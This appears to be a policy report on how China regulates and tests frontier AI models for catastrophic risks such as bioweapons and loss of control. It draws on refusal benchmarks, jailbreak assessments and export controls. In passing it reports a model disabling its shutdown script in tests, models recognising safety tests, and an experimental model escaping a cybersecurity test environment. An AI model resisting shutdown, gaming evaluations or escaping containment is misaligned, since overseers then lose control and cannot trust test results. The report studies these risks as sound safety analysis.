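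Chinese scholars have already drafted AI laws. The best known draft is the Model Artificial Intelligence Law, which a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published in 2023. Zhang and colleagues explain that it would require providers to set up a safety risk management system in advance and to assess their models' risks before and during deployment. Experts have kept writing and revising drafts, including in 2026. These drafts show that Chinese lawyers know how to write such a duty, but not that the government intends to impose it.

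### Companies' commitments and the yellow and red lines

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed AI safety commitments under the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. The tests would include red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and alignment checks, which examine whether it behaves as its developers intend. The companies also promised to set up procedures for addressing vulnerabilities and other risks.

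Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported, and presented it as China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. In July 2025 the association convened the session that updated the commitments, and five companies that had not signed in 2024 joined. The new text calls for closer assessment of how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields" and for measures to prevent abuse in high-risk scenarios. Zhang and colleagues read this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse, but it is indirect at best, since a company could satisfy the wording by studying financial fraud.

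Three Chinese developers, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, had made a more specific promise at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. With 17 other companies, they agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. By the end of 2025, none of the three had published the safety framework this required, and neither had several other signatories.

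The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework offers Chinese developers a model for such thresholds. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI published it in July 2025. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks unacceptable risk. There are lines for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. For biology, one red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". A developer using the framework would go through these steps:

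1. Before training, it predicts the new model's abilities from scaling laws, which relate performance to the amount of data and computing power.
2. Before release, it tests the model. The biology tests include WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers skills used in laboratory research.
3. If the model approaches a yellow line, the developer adds protections and oversight before going further.
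4. If the model crosses a red line, the developer may have to restrict its release or stop developing it.
5. After release, it continues to monitor the model.

This is much closer to a catastrophe test than anything in the filing process. But a good score on written questions doesn't prove that the model could guide a novice through real laboratory work. The developer also runs the tests and decides how to respond.

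The idea has since gained wider support. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the means to shut a system down. The contributors include staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax. However, the report states that it does not represent the position of any institution or country, so these companies have not promised to follow it. It ranks crime and misuse, false information and failures of critical systems as more pressing because they already cause harm.

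### A proposal for compulsory safety policies

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, want the government to make such thresholds compulsory. They note that Chinese rules require assessment before launch and reporting of incidents, but do little to reduce catastrophic risk while a company is developing a model. They compare the missing safeguards to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes.

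Their remedy is the frontier safety policy, a document in which a developer commits itself in advance to "if-then" rules. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 12 companies had one by December 2025. It has four parts:

- thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- safety measures planned for each threshold
- a commitment to test for those capabilities
- contingency plans for an emergency

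Under the proposal, a developer filing a chatbot with regulators would submit its safety policy along with the paperwork on training data. The policy would have to name several thresholds above the model's current abilities and specify the safeguards for each. The model would also have to pass tests for catastrophic risk, perhaps based on Shanghai AI Laboratory's methods. Regulators could let companies choose their own thresholds, as California's 2025 frontier AI law does, or require particular safeguards at official thresholds.

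Using the filing system is practical because developers already depend on it to reach the Chinese public. The policy would also cover capabilities that the model does not yet have, so the filing for one chatbot would commit the company to safeguards for its successors. That would partly make up for how late the filing process happens, but not for models that a company only ever uses internally.

The proposal's success would depend on who sets the thresholds. A company that sets its own can make them so high that no model reaches them. Official thresholds would be harder to evade, though the regulator may lack the expertise to set them. Zhang and colleagues accept that companies may underreport problems and that tests work best for dangers someone has anticipated. They also point out that companies can abandon voluntary policies. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development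 if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. Zhang and colleagues see this as a reason to put the requirement into law, so that it would apply to competitors too.

### Whether guidance becomes binding

On a hopeful reading, this guidance follows the usual pattern of Chinese regulation, which begins with non-binding documents and hardens as officials learn what works. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes how the CAC has held back from new binding laws since its generative AI rules but keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that the framework is not mandatory but gives regulators a yardstick for judging companies (杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). On a sceptical reading,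 the guidance lets China appear responsible abroad while its developers carry on as before.

Several cases support the hopeful reading. The Party's December 2020 call for measures on recommendation algorithms led to a binding rule within about a year. The rules on AI companions went from public draft to enforcement in about seven months. Principles on AI ethics took longer, but the expert committee's 2021 norms preceded binding rules on ethics review in 2026. In each case, though, regulators already knew the subject, and in the first two the public could already see the harm.

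The history of the generative AI standard is a closer test because it involves the same committee and the same risks. In February 2024, TC260 issued an early version of the basic security requirements, which told providers to "pay close attention" to long-term risks, including models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. TC260's draft national standard that May no longer specified the long-term risks, according to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. The final standard of April 2025 also covered only current harms.

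The guidance did become more binding, since the CAC now uses the standard to judge filings, but TC260 removed the part about catastrophic risks along the way. It may have done so because there were no agreed tests for such risks, not because officials thought them unimportant, since it included weapons and loss of control in its voluntary framework just a few months after the May draft. Whatever the motive, this removed the only reference to these dangers in a document that later governed developers' access to the market.

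Something similar happened to a safety benchmark run by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute. The first edition, in April 2024, tested for "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". The translation newsletter ChinAI pointed out that the results published a year later covered only hallucination, models' tendency to make things up. Hallucination is easier to measure and matters more to customers.

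Concordia AI considers the amended Cybersecurity Law mainly a policy signal that creates no new obligations for developers.

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread rapidly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026, drew a much faster response. In February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that the agent's blurred "trust boundaries" could allow unauthorised actions or a malicious takeover. In March the national computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Regulators moved that month to restrict its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. Zhang and colleagues call the possible deletions a limited but real example of AI departing from what its user intended. TC260 has since published a 90-page report on agents, according to aisafetychina,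 and added an appendix on them to version 3.0 of the framework.

The hopeful reading is therefore right about how China often makes rules, but the sceptical one fits the record on catastrophic risk so far. More than two years after the first framework, no binding Chinese rule requires developers to test whether their models could help with biological weapons or escape human control. Two years isn't long, since the ethics norms took more than four to lead to binding rules, and official concern is clearly rising. But regulators have moved fastest on harms they could already see, as with OpenClaw. That is a poor way to prevent an engineered pandemic, because the first visible incident could be the catastrophe.

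## What tests show about safeguards on Chinese models

Even without a rule requiring it, Chinese developers can train their models to refuse dangerous requests or add filters that block them. Many have also promised to test their models before release. Outside tests are the best evidence of what developers do in practice.

Some of these tests measure capability, or how much a model could help someone if it never refused. Others measure safeguards, which determine how much of that help a user gets. A model that answers every question about viruses may do little harm if its answers are wrong.

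### Concordia AI's risk scores

Concordia AI runs the first Chinese platform for monitoring catastrophic risk from AI models, the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Its first edition, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It rates models in four areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

A model's Capability Score comes from tests of relevant skills, and its Safety Score from tests such as whether it refuses harmful requests. Concordia combines them into a Risk Index, which is highest for capable models with weak safeguards. The separate scores still matter because models with the same index can pose different dangers. In a simplified index that multiplies capability by the unsafe share of responses, a model with a capability of 90 that behaves safely 80 percent of the time scores 18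 (90 × 0.2), and so does a model with a capability of 30 that behaves safely 40 percent of the time (30 × 0.6). But the first is much more dangerous in the hands of anyone who gets past its safeguards.

In the 2025 edition, the highest Risk Index for biology had risen 38 percent in a year. Four models beat human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, and two beat them at planning cloning experiments. Safeguards were poor. On one set of harmful biology requests, only 40 percent of models refused more than four in five. On a harder set, only 15 percent refused that many, and 35 percent refused fewer than one in five.

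The American GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk in all four areas. Among Chinese models, biological risk rose early in the year and then fell in the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families, but climbed steeply in Tencent's Hunyuan family.

According to Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, the next update, for the first quarter of 2026, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, after launching version 2.0 of the platform, Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Both findings can be true if capabilities grew faster than safeguards improved. The new version may also score models differently, so a severalfold rise in the index need not mean a severalfold rise in danger.

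### Refusals of dangerous biology questions

The most detailed comparison of biological safeguards is *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), from the US biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The researchers tested 52 models from ten developers between April and July 2026. Fifteen specialists wrote 398 questions that a model should refuse to answer for ordinary users, and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. The researchers asked each model every question ten times.

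| Model | Country | Weights | Dangerous questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | Closed | 96.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | United States | Closed | 80.2% in May, 68.0% in July |
| GPT-5.5 | United States | Closed | 67.2% in May, 52.3% in July |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | Closed | 45.5% in May, 73.5% in July |
| GPT-oss 120B | United States | Open | 47.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | China | Open | 33.4% |
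| Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | Open | Below 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | United States | Open | Below 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | Open | 5.6% |

The Chinese models clearly did worse than the leading American ones. But the study classes all the Chinese models as open-weight, and no open-weight model from any country refused half of the dangerous questions. OpenAI's two open models did somewhat better than the best Chinese model, while Meta's Llama did not. Models from Mistral, a French company, refused only about one in ten. Much of the apparent gap between China and the West is therefore a gap between open and closed models. The gap still matters for leakage, because Chinese companies publish many of the capable open models.

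DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 questions, and combining six models raised the total only to 388. Someone using V3.1 would therefore have little need to shop around for a more permissive model, as a buyer of DNA might shop around for a more permissive supplier. However, Marshall and colleagues did not grade the answers for accuracy, and an older model like V3.1 may often be wrong.

The testers also asked each question directly, without trying to trick the models or continuing the conversation. The results also go out of date quickly, as the swings between May and July show. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that the share of dangerous questions refused by Grok 4.7, another American model, fell from 88.5 percent to about 80 percent within a month.

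*RefusalBench*, a comparison of 18 leading models on biological research questions, found no significant link between a developer's home jurisdiction and how often its models refused. Refusal rates depended much more on the individual provider. This is useful evidence against a difference between jurisdictions, but a comparison this small could easily miss one. The sample included only one European model, and the American models fell into two very different groups.

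The two benchmarks also gave different results for Kimi K2.6, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot. It refused 95 percent of the questions in *RefusalBench* but fewer than 30 percent of the dangerous ones in the SecureBio test. The questions differed, and the testers may have used the model through services with different filters. The 95 percent figure is not very reassuring, because Kimi refused more than 90 percent of questions at each of three levels of risk. On a scale from 0 (no separation of acceptable from dangerous questions) to 1 (perfect separation), it scored 0.09, while Grok 4.20 scored 0.787 with far fewer refusals.

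### Government and independent tests in 2026

Two American evaluations of Chinese models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that its general capabilities were about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, released on 17 July, also covered biological safeguards. GLM-5.2 is made by Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. The model seemed harder to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring its safeguards, than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated (CAISI, 2026). But CAISI also found that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with, and that it would help develop cyber exploits, which use software flaws to attack computers.

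SaferAI, a safety non-profit, reached a harsher conclusion about the same model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in dual-use biology or offensive cyber work. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it.

British and American officials jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, but only for cyberattacks. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities (2026) found it well behind the best American models. Kimi K3 did not achieve full control of the target in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the strongest models averaged 20. On a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, though it completed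 the whole attack once in ten attempts. The testers had switched off the American models' main safeguards to measure their full ability, so these scores compare what the models can do, not what ordinary users could get from them.

That gap seems to have narrowed within weeks. According to a November report by two US congressional committees, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), NIST called Zhipu's newest model the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released. In September an American developer had judged the model's ability to build complete exploits comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. NIST's finding is harder to dismiss than the claims of the developer, which competes with Zhipu, or the committees, which want American alternatives to Chinese models, because both have reasons to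 stress the danger.

In September 2026 the security firm Mindgard reported that two Kimi models could be made to give advice on biological weapons. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, responded that it welcomed outside scrutiny and had seen high refusal rates in its own tests (bdnews24.com, *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits*, 2026).

Chinese organisations test domestic models too. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated institute, rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, classing two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* identifies these as tests of coding models and withdraws the newsletter's earlier conclusion that CAICT's safety benchmark had narrowed largely to hallucination. CAICT's testing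 is therefore broader than the newsletter had suggested. But CAICT left most of the reported results anonymous, so users often can't tell which model failed.

### DeepSeek with and without guardrails

The fullest public test of a single Chinese model is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (November 2026). DeepSeek commissioned and paid for it, but Concordia designed and ran the tests, agreed the fee in advance and gave DeepSeek no veto over the findings. Concordia compared the model with its April predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

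In biology, the model exceeded human baselines on some tests and could help people troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences. But its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open models in all five areas tested. Its safety had improved substantially since April.

Concordia also measured the effect of guardrails, which are extra protections that a hosting service can add around the model. The model broke safety rules much more often without them. When testers kept adapting their attacks to get past its safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its resistance to these attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

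DeepSeek can evidently offer a much safer service when it runs the model on its own servers. Someone who downloads the weights doesn't get the protections DeepSeek adds there, even if they make no attempt to remove the model's built-in safeguards. Good test results for DeepSeek's own service therefore give little assurance about copies running elsewhere.

### Whether Chinese models match Western ones on biology

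Critics of China often claim that its models match Western ones on dual-use biology but have weaker safeguards. One source for the claim about capability is a score on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests models on practical laboratory problems. *Red Lines*, a 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, notes that DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 percent, compared with a human average of 22.6 percent. This comparison with people does not show whether the model matches American ones.

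Direct comparisons suggest that Chinese models trail the leading US models by a few months rather than matching them. SaferAI found a gap of that size between GLM-5.2 and both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts the general lead of closed models over open ones at about four months. CAISI estimated a longer gap of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but that figure covers general capability and a different model.

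The claim about safeguards has better support. CAISI, SaferAI and SecureBio all found GLM-5.2's safeguards weaker than those of leading American models, although the open American and French models show that weak safeguards are not unique to Chinese models.

A lag of a few months offers little protection if the leading models are already dangerous. Anthropic applied strong biological safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue a known biological weapon. An open model that reaches the same level four months later could offer similar help with far fewer refusals.

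The value of such help in a laboratory is less certain. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which AI models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant overall advantage in virology-related lab work. The models showed signs of helping with some steps, and so many people in both groups failed to finish that the trial could have missed a real effect. Newer models may also be more useful.

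### The 31 published results from 857 releases

Chinese companies rarely publish their own safety test results. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match published safety results to 31 of them (3.6 percent), and only nine (1.1 percent) had a result available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models, and the other 13 had some disclosure but no result that clearly belonged to the model.

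The companies could have tested their models privately, so these numbers do not prove that they skipped testing. The CAC does not publish scores from the assessments that public chatbots must pass. A company might also withhold a biological test because the details could help an attacker, although it could still publish a summary.

The count also gives every release equal weight. Many were probably small or specialised models that posed little danger, since the nine companies averaged about 95 releases each in under six years. A count limited to the most capable models would be more informative.

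Even so, the figure for results at launch is worrying for open-weight models. Users can't judge a private test, and a result published after the weights are out can't change the decision to release them.

Nobody appears to have counted Western releases in the same way, so how far 3.6 percent falls below the Western rate is unknown. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight American and Chinese companies, but covers only one model from each. Leading American developers publish biological risk assessments for their flagship models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If SemiAnalysis counted all their minor releases too, their percentages would probably be much lower than that practice suggests.

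Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond when the Future of Life Institute surveyed nine developers for its summer 2026 safety index, but neither did the American company xAI or the French company Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### Models that recognise a test

Tests of a model's behaviour assume that it will act the same way in ordinary use, but that assumption is weakening as models learn to recognise tests. In June 2026 the Singapore laboratory Neo Research found that models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu had gone within months from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American models. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80 percent on the same measure, so more capable models seem more likely to recognise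 tests in both countries.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group that took no money from DeepSeek, tested the company's V4.1 Flash model in October. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that, when warned of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39 percent of tests. The rate fell to 2 percent when the model was explicitly told to allow shutdown. Concordia found a similar rate for V4 Pro without guardrails, 40 percent, and a rate of 12 percent with them. Both groups found that the models often seemed to detect that they were being tested, which affected the tests.

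The shutdown figures are a poor guide to how often models would disable a shutdown script in a real office. They could be too low, since a model might behave well because the scenario looks monitored, or too high, since it might disable the script because the scenario looks fictional.

Tests are better at exposing poor safeguards than at confirming good ones. If a model gives a correct and dangerous answer to a biology question, the information is real whether or not the model treated the question as a test. A refusal is weaker evidence of safety, because the model might answer the same question in normal use.

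### Delayed weights, cyber limits and new safety staff

Several Chinese developers became visibly more cautious in the second half of 2026. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages and at first held back its weights because of cybersecurity risk. In October, AI Safety in China reported that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's use for offensive cyber work and that ByteDance had set up a safety department. DeepSeek also chose to pay for an outside assessment and accepted the publication of unflattering results.

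These voluntary steps are meaningful because each requires the developer to give up some sales, staff or reputation. They also show that companies can act before Beijing requires it. But only a few companies have taken them, and those companies remain free to reverse them.

The limits at Zhipu and Moonshot also concern cyberattacks, where recent gains have been most obvious. Delaying the release of a model's weights can help there, because it gives software makers time to fix flaws. A delay of a few weeks would do much less against biological misuse, since developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than patching a program. For biology, a developer would have to decide before publishing the weights whether the model is safe to release at all.

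## Whether Chinese rules cover models and biological goods sent abroad

China's AI rules mostly apply to what people inside the country can use. Zhipu and Moonshot chose to delay releasing model weights or limit cyber use, though Chinese law required neither. China's export controls do cover biological goods sent abroad, but they only work if the seller knows what is in the parcel.

### Where the generative AI rules stop

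The Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China (Article 2). Article 20 lets the CAC have foreign services blocked if they reach Chinese users and break Chinese rules. The Measures give officials no similar duty towards Chinese services that reach users in other countries, such as Brazil.

If the Hangzhou company offers its chatbot in Jakarta but not on the mainland, it does not have to file the chatbot, test it against the national standard or suspend users who misuse it. If it offers the same model in both places, Indonesian users may get some benefit from the Chinese tests, which examine the model's answers before any filtering. But the company could run a different version abroad. Extending the filing rule to foreign users would do little to reduce catastrophic risk, because the standard does not require test questions about weapons.

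The rules are less clear about downloadable weights. A file on a website is not obviously a "service", so a developer that published weights and ran no chatbot in China could plausibly argue that it need not register. The leading developers do run chatbots in China, but the duties fall on the operator of a service rather than the publisher of the model. A company in Shanghai that builds a public chatbot on Qwen must register it, while one in Berlin has no duty under Chinese law and can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

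Chinese AI models are widely distributed abroad. They made up 41 percent of a recent year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to Just Security. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that seven of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can choose among many models, were Chinese and open-weight. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports more than 10 billion downloads in total, though this is not a count of users because computers often fetch the same file repeatedly. Developers have also built more than 200,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family, which would still exist after any future Chinese ban.

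### The draft export controls of October 2026

China has a separate system for technology exports. Hogan Lovells explains that a government catalogue sorts technologies into three groups. Exporters need a licence for restricted technologies and may not export prohibited ones. For the rest, they only have to file the contract.

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 14 as prohibited and 26 as restricted. Twenty-three concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The ministries took comments until 15 November.

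The Ministry of Commerce's proposed AI bans cover models trained on "core data" (the most sensitive category in Chinese data law) and powerful agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. They also cover AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code. The ministry would restrict AI tools that help find software flaws, some chip designs, and models trained on "important data" (a less sensitive category).

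The core technology of a large model would also be restricted if the model meets any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The second and third tests matter because the first would miss some very large models. A common estimate of training calculations is 6 × the parameters used for each token × the number of tokens, where a token is a short piece of text. Many recent models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. A model with 3 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁴, calculations, which is less than a tenth of the first test's threshold.

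The Chinese magazine 南风窗 has applied the tests to current models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion but would still be covered because of its ranking. Only ERNIE would face much practical restriction, because Baidu has kept it closed. The published versions of the other three are exempt as technology that is already public.

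None of these tests measures how dangerous a model is. A small virology model could fall below all three and still be more useful to a weapon-maker than a much larger general model.

### Online access, open release and private deployment

How a company sends a restricted model abroad makes a great difference under the draft.

| What the company does | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through a website, an app or an API (a connection for other software) | No export licence |
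| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | No export licence |
| Shares weights or papers that are already public | No export licence |
| Publishes weights for the first time | Automatic licence |
| Installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Sells the technology to a foreign owner | Ordinary licence |

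This order makes little sense as protection against catastrophe. If a bank in Singapore runs a Chinese model on its own servers, officials know who has it and can attach conditions to the licence. They can do neither when a model is released openly, yet the ministry promises to license open releases almost immediately.

The order makes more sense if Beijing's main worry is losing technology to a foreign rival. 南风窗 connects the draft with Manus, an AI agent company that developed its product in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese officials prohibited the purchase in April 2026 and ordered the parties to undo it, and Manus announced in August that it was operating independently again. A sale like that gives the technology to one foreign company, unlike an open release, which everybody can use, including other Chinese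 companies.

Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register before exporting any listed technology. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is covered. On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state television, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, published models openly and licensed them for use abroad. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that foreigners could already use DeepSeek, so the registration did not open a new market. Both companies finished registering within six days of the announcement, so registration can't have involved much scrutiny, though they may have tested their models earlier.

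Foreign and Chinese observers have mostly concluded that open releases will continue. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, described the controls in a headline as "not the end of open weight". ChinaTalk highlighted the interim registration, which already applies although the catalogue is only a draft. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is letting the outflow continue while making clear that it can stop it.

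Thorbecke's point about power is the one that matters for safety. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on open-weight models have to work at particular chokepoints. An automatic licence creates a chokepoint just before publication. The ministry could withhold the licence until a developer submitted results from tests for biological misuse, but nothing in its explanation of the draft suggests that it plans to.

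### Gain-of-function platforms and gene therapies

The draft's five biomedical items cover pathogens, cell and gene therapy, and drugs made from short pieces of nucleic acid. Liu (2026), in *China looks to ban foreign acquisitions of critical biopharma platforms*, reports that the Chinese government wants to block foreign purchases of several kinds of proprietary platforms, including those for pathogen gain-of-function work. China's laboratory rules, however, do not treat gain-of-function research as a separate category.

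The ministry says the pathogen ban would protect people everywhere as well as China's own biosecurity. The ban would make it harder for a foreign company or government to buy a ready-made method for altering viruses. It would not stop Chinese laboratories from using the same method at home, where an accident could start a pandemic that spreads abroad. The ban may also not cover methods already published in papers. The draft exempts published AI methods, and the ministry's answers leave unclear whether published pathogen methods are exempt too.

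The gene therapy controls are easier to explain commercially. Chinese companies could not transfer their platforms themselves, but they could still license them to foreign partners or use them for contract work for foreign customers. These are the deals that bring in money, and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) values foreign licensing of innovative Chinese drugs at more than $130 billion in 2025. The ministry also promises automatic licences for restricted biomedical technology in public health emergencies, which is sensible if another country needs help quickly.

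### Controls on pathogens, toxins and equipment

China has controlled exports of biological goods for much longer. The State Council's 2002 rules required a licence to export listed pathogens, toxins, genetic material and equipment. The buyer had to promise not to use them for weapons, not to change the declared use, and not to pass them on without China's consent. Exporters could not sell even an unlisted item if they knew the buyer wanted it for biological weapons.

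The 2024 regulation on dual-use items replaced these rules and the similar ones for nuclear, missile and chemical goods. Trivium China's *State Council releases export control regs for dual-use items* (2024) says it brings China's system closer to Western models, with the Ministry of Commerce in charge of enforcement. According to Caixin Global's *Caixin Explains China's New Export Controls and How They Will Work* (2024), exporters must disclose the end use and the final user, a requirement that replaces an older registration system. The ministry can also apply controls to some goods made abroad with Chinese components or technology. Geopolitechs' *China's New Export Control Regulations* stresses that the ministry "may" do so, whereas the comparable American rules apply more automatically.

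The unified control list, in force since December 2024, combined about 700 items from older lists without changing what they covered. A separate licensing catalogue matches those items to customs codes. China Briefing's *Dual-Use Items and Technology Import/Export License Management Catalogue* (2026) reports about 70 new items in the 2026 edition of that catalogue, but this is weak evidence of stricter biological controls because many of China's recent additions have been metals such as gallium and rare earths.

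On paper, China's biological controls resemble those of the Australia Group, to which it does not belong.

| Subject | Australia Group | China |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogens and toxins | Common lists for human, animal and plant diseases | Its own list, which overlaps heavily |
| Synthetic DNA | Covered if it codes for certain dangerous genes or toxins; a note mentions chemical synthesis | Probably covered if linked to a listed microbe's ability to cause disease |
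| Production equipment | Fermenters, separators, freeze-dryers and other items | Similar items |
| Benchtop DNA synthesisers | Automated machines that make accurate pieces longer than 1,500 letters | Unclear |
| Unlisted goods for weapons | Licence needed if the exporter knows or officials warn it | Similar rule |
| Buyers refused elsewhere | Members share refusals and consult each other | No access to the group's notices |

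It is unclear whether China's export list covers synthetic DNA, because its wording dates from 2002, before mail-order genes were cheap. The list seems to follow the Australia Group's language of the time, which included genes outside an organism as well as modified organisms. Its drafters could hardly have anticipated benchtop machines that print genes. The ministry could clarify the status of both synthetic DNA and these machines with a short amendment.

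Suppose a laboratory in Dubai orders a gene that helps a listed virus cause severe disease from a company in Shenzhen. If the gene is on the list, the sale should go as follows:

1. The company recognises that the order contains a controlled sequence.
2. It applies to the Ministry of Commerce, naming the laboratory and the intended use.
3. The ministry decides, normally within 45 working days.
4. Customs releases the parcel once it has seen the licence.

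An order arrives as a long string of letters, and a company that does not screen it will not know whether it needs a licence to export the DNA. Customs officers are unlikely to notice either, because DNA that needs a licence looks the same as harmless DNA. So a Chinese company has a legal reason to screen foreign orders even though no Chinese rule requires it to. BGI and GenScript already screen orders and are well placed to comply, but a small supplier with no screening software could break the licensing rule for years without realising it.

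China's written rules are stricter for exports of biological goods than for domestic sales, although its interest in avoiding an outbreak would suggest the opposite. The reason is probably diplomatic, since the Biological Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540 oblige China to keep such goods from foreign weapon-makers. Enforcement is harder to judge because the best-documented Chinese prosecutions over biological exports concern pregnant women's blood. Those cases are weak evidence of how well officials control pathogens or DNA.

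### The Chinese argument over open weights

Xi Jinping has encouraged open release more clearly than he has questioned it. In July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, he urged participants at a major AI conference in Shanghai to use what he called a rare chance to promote open-source AI. In the same speech he warned about the speed of AI's progress. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) suggests that limits on openness may now be necessary.

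Yuyuan Tantian makes the fullest case that releasing models openly is safe. Training a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips, but testing one takes far less computing power. If developers publish weights, universities, small companies and governments can look for dangers themselves instead of trusting the developer. On this view, the American approach of restricting capable models to a few organizations leaves only those organizations able to check them.

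An incident in the summer of 2026 gives this argument some support. An experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. According to Hall, Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weight model after commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code. An attacker might also need a model with fewer restrictions.

The argument is much weaker for biology. Openness helps testers discover that a model explains how to enhance a virus, and they can warn people, but no patch will remove that knowledge from copies already downloaded. TC260 makes a similar point in its framework, so foreigners are not the only ones with doubts.

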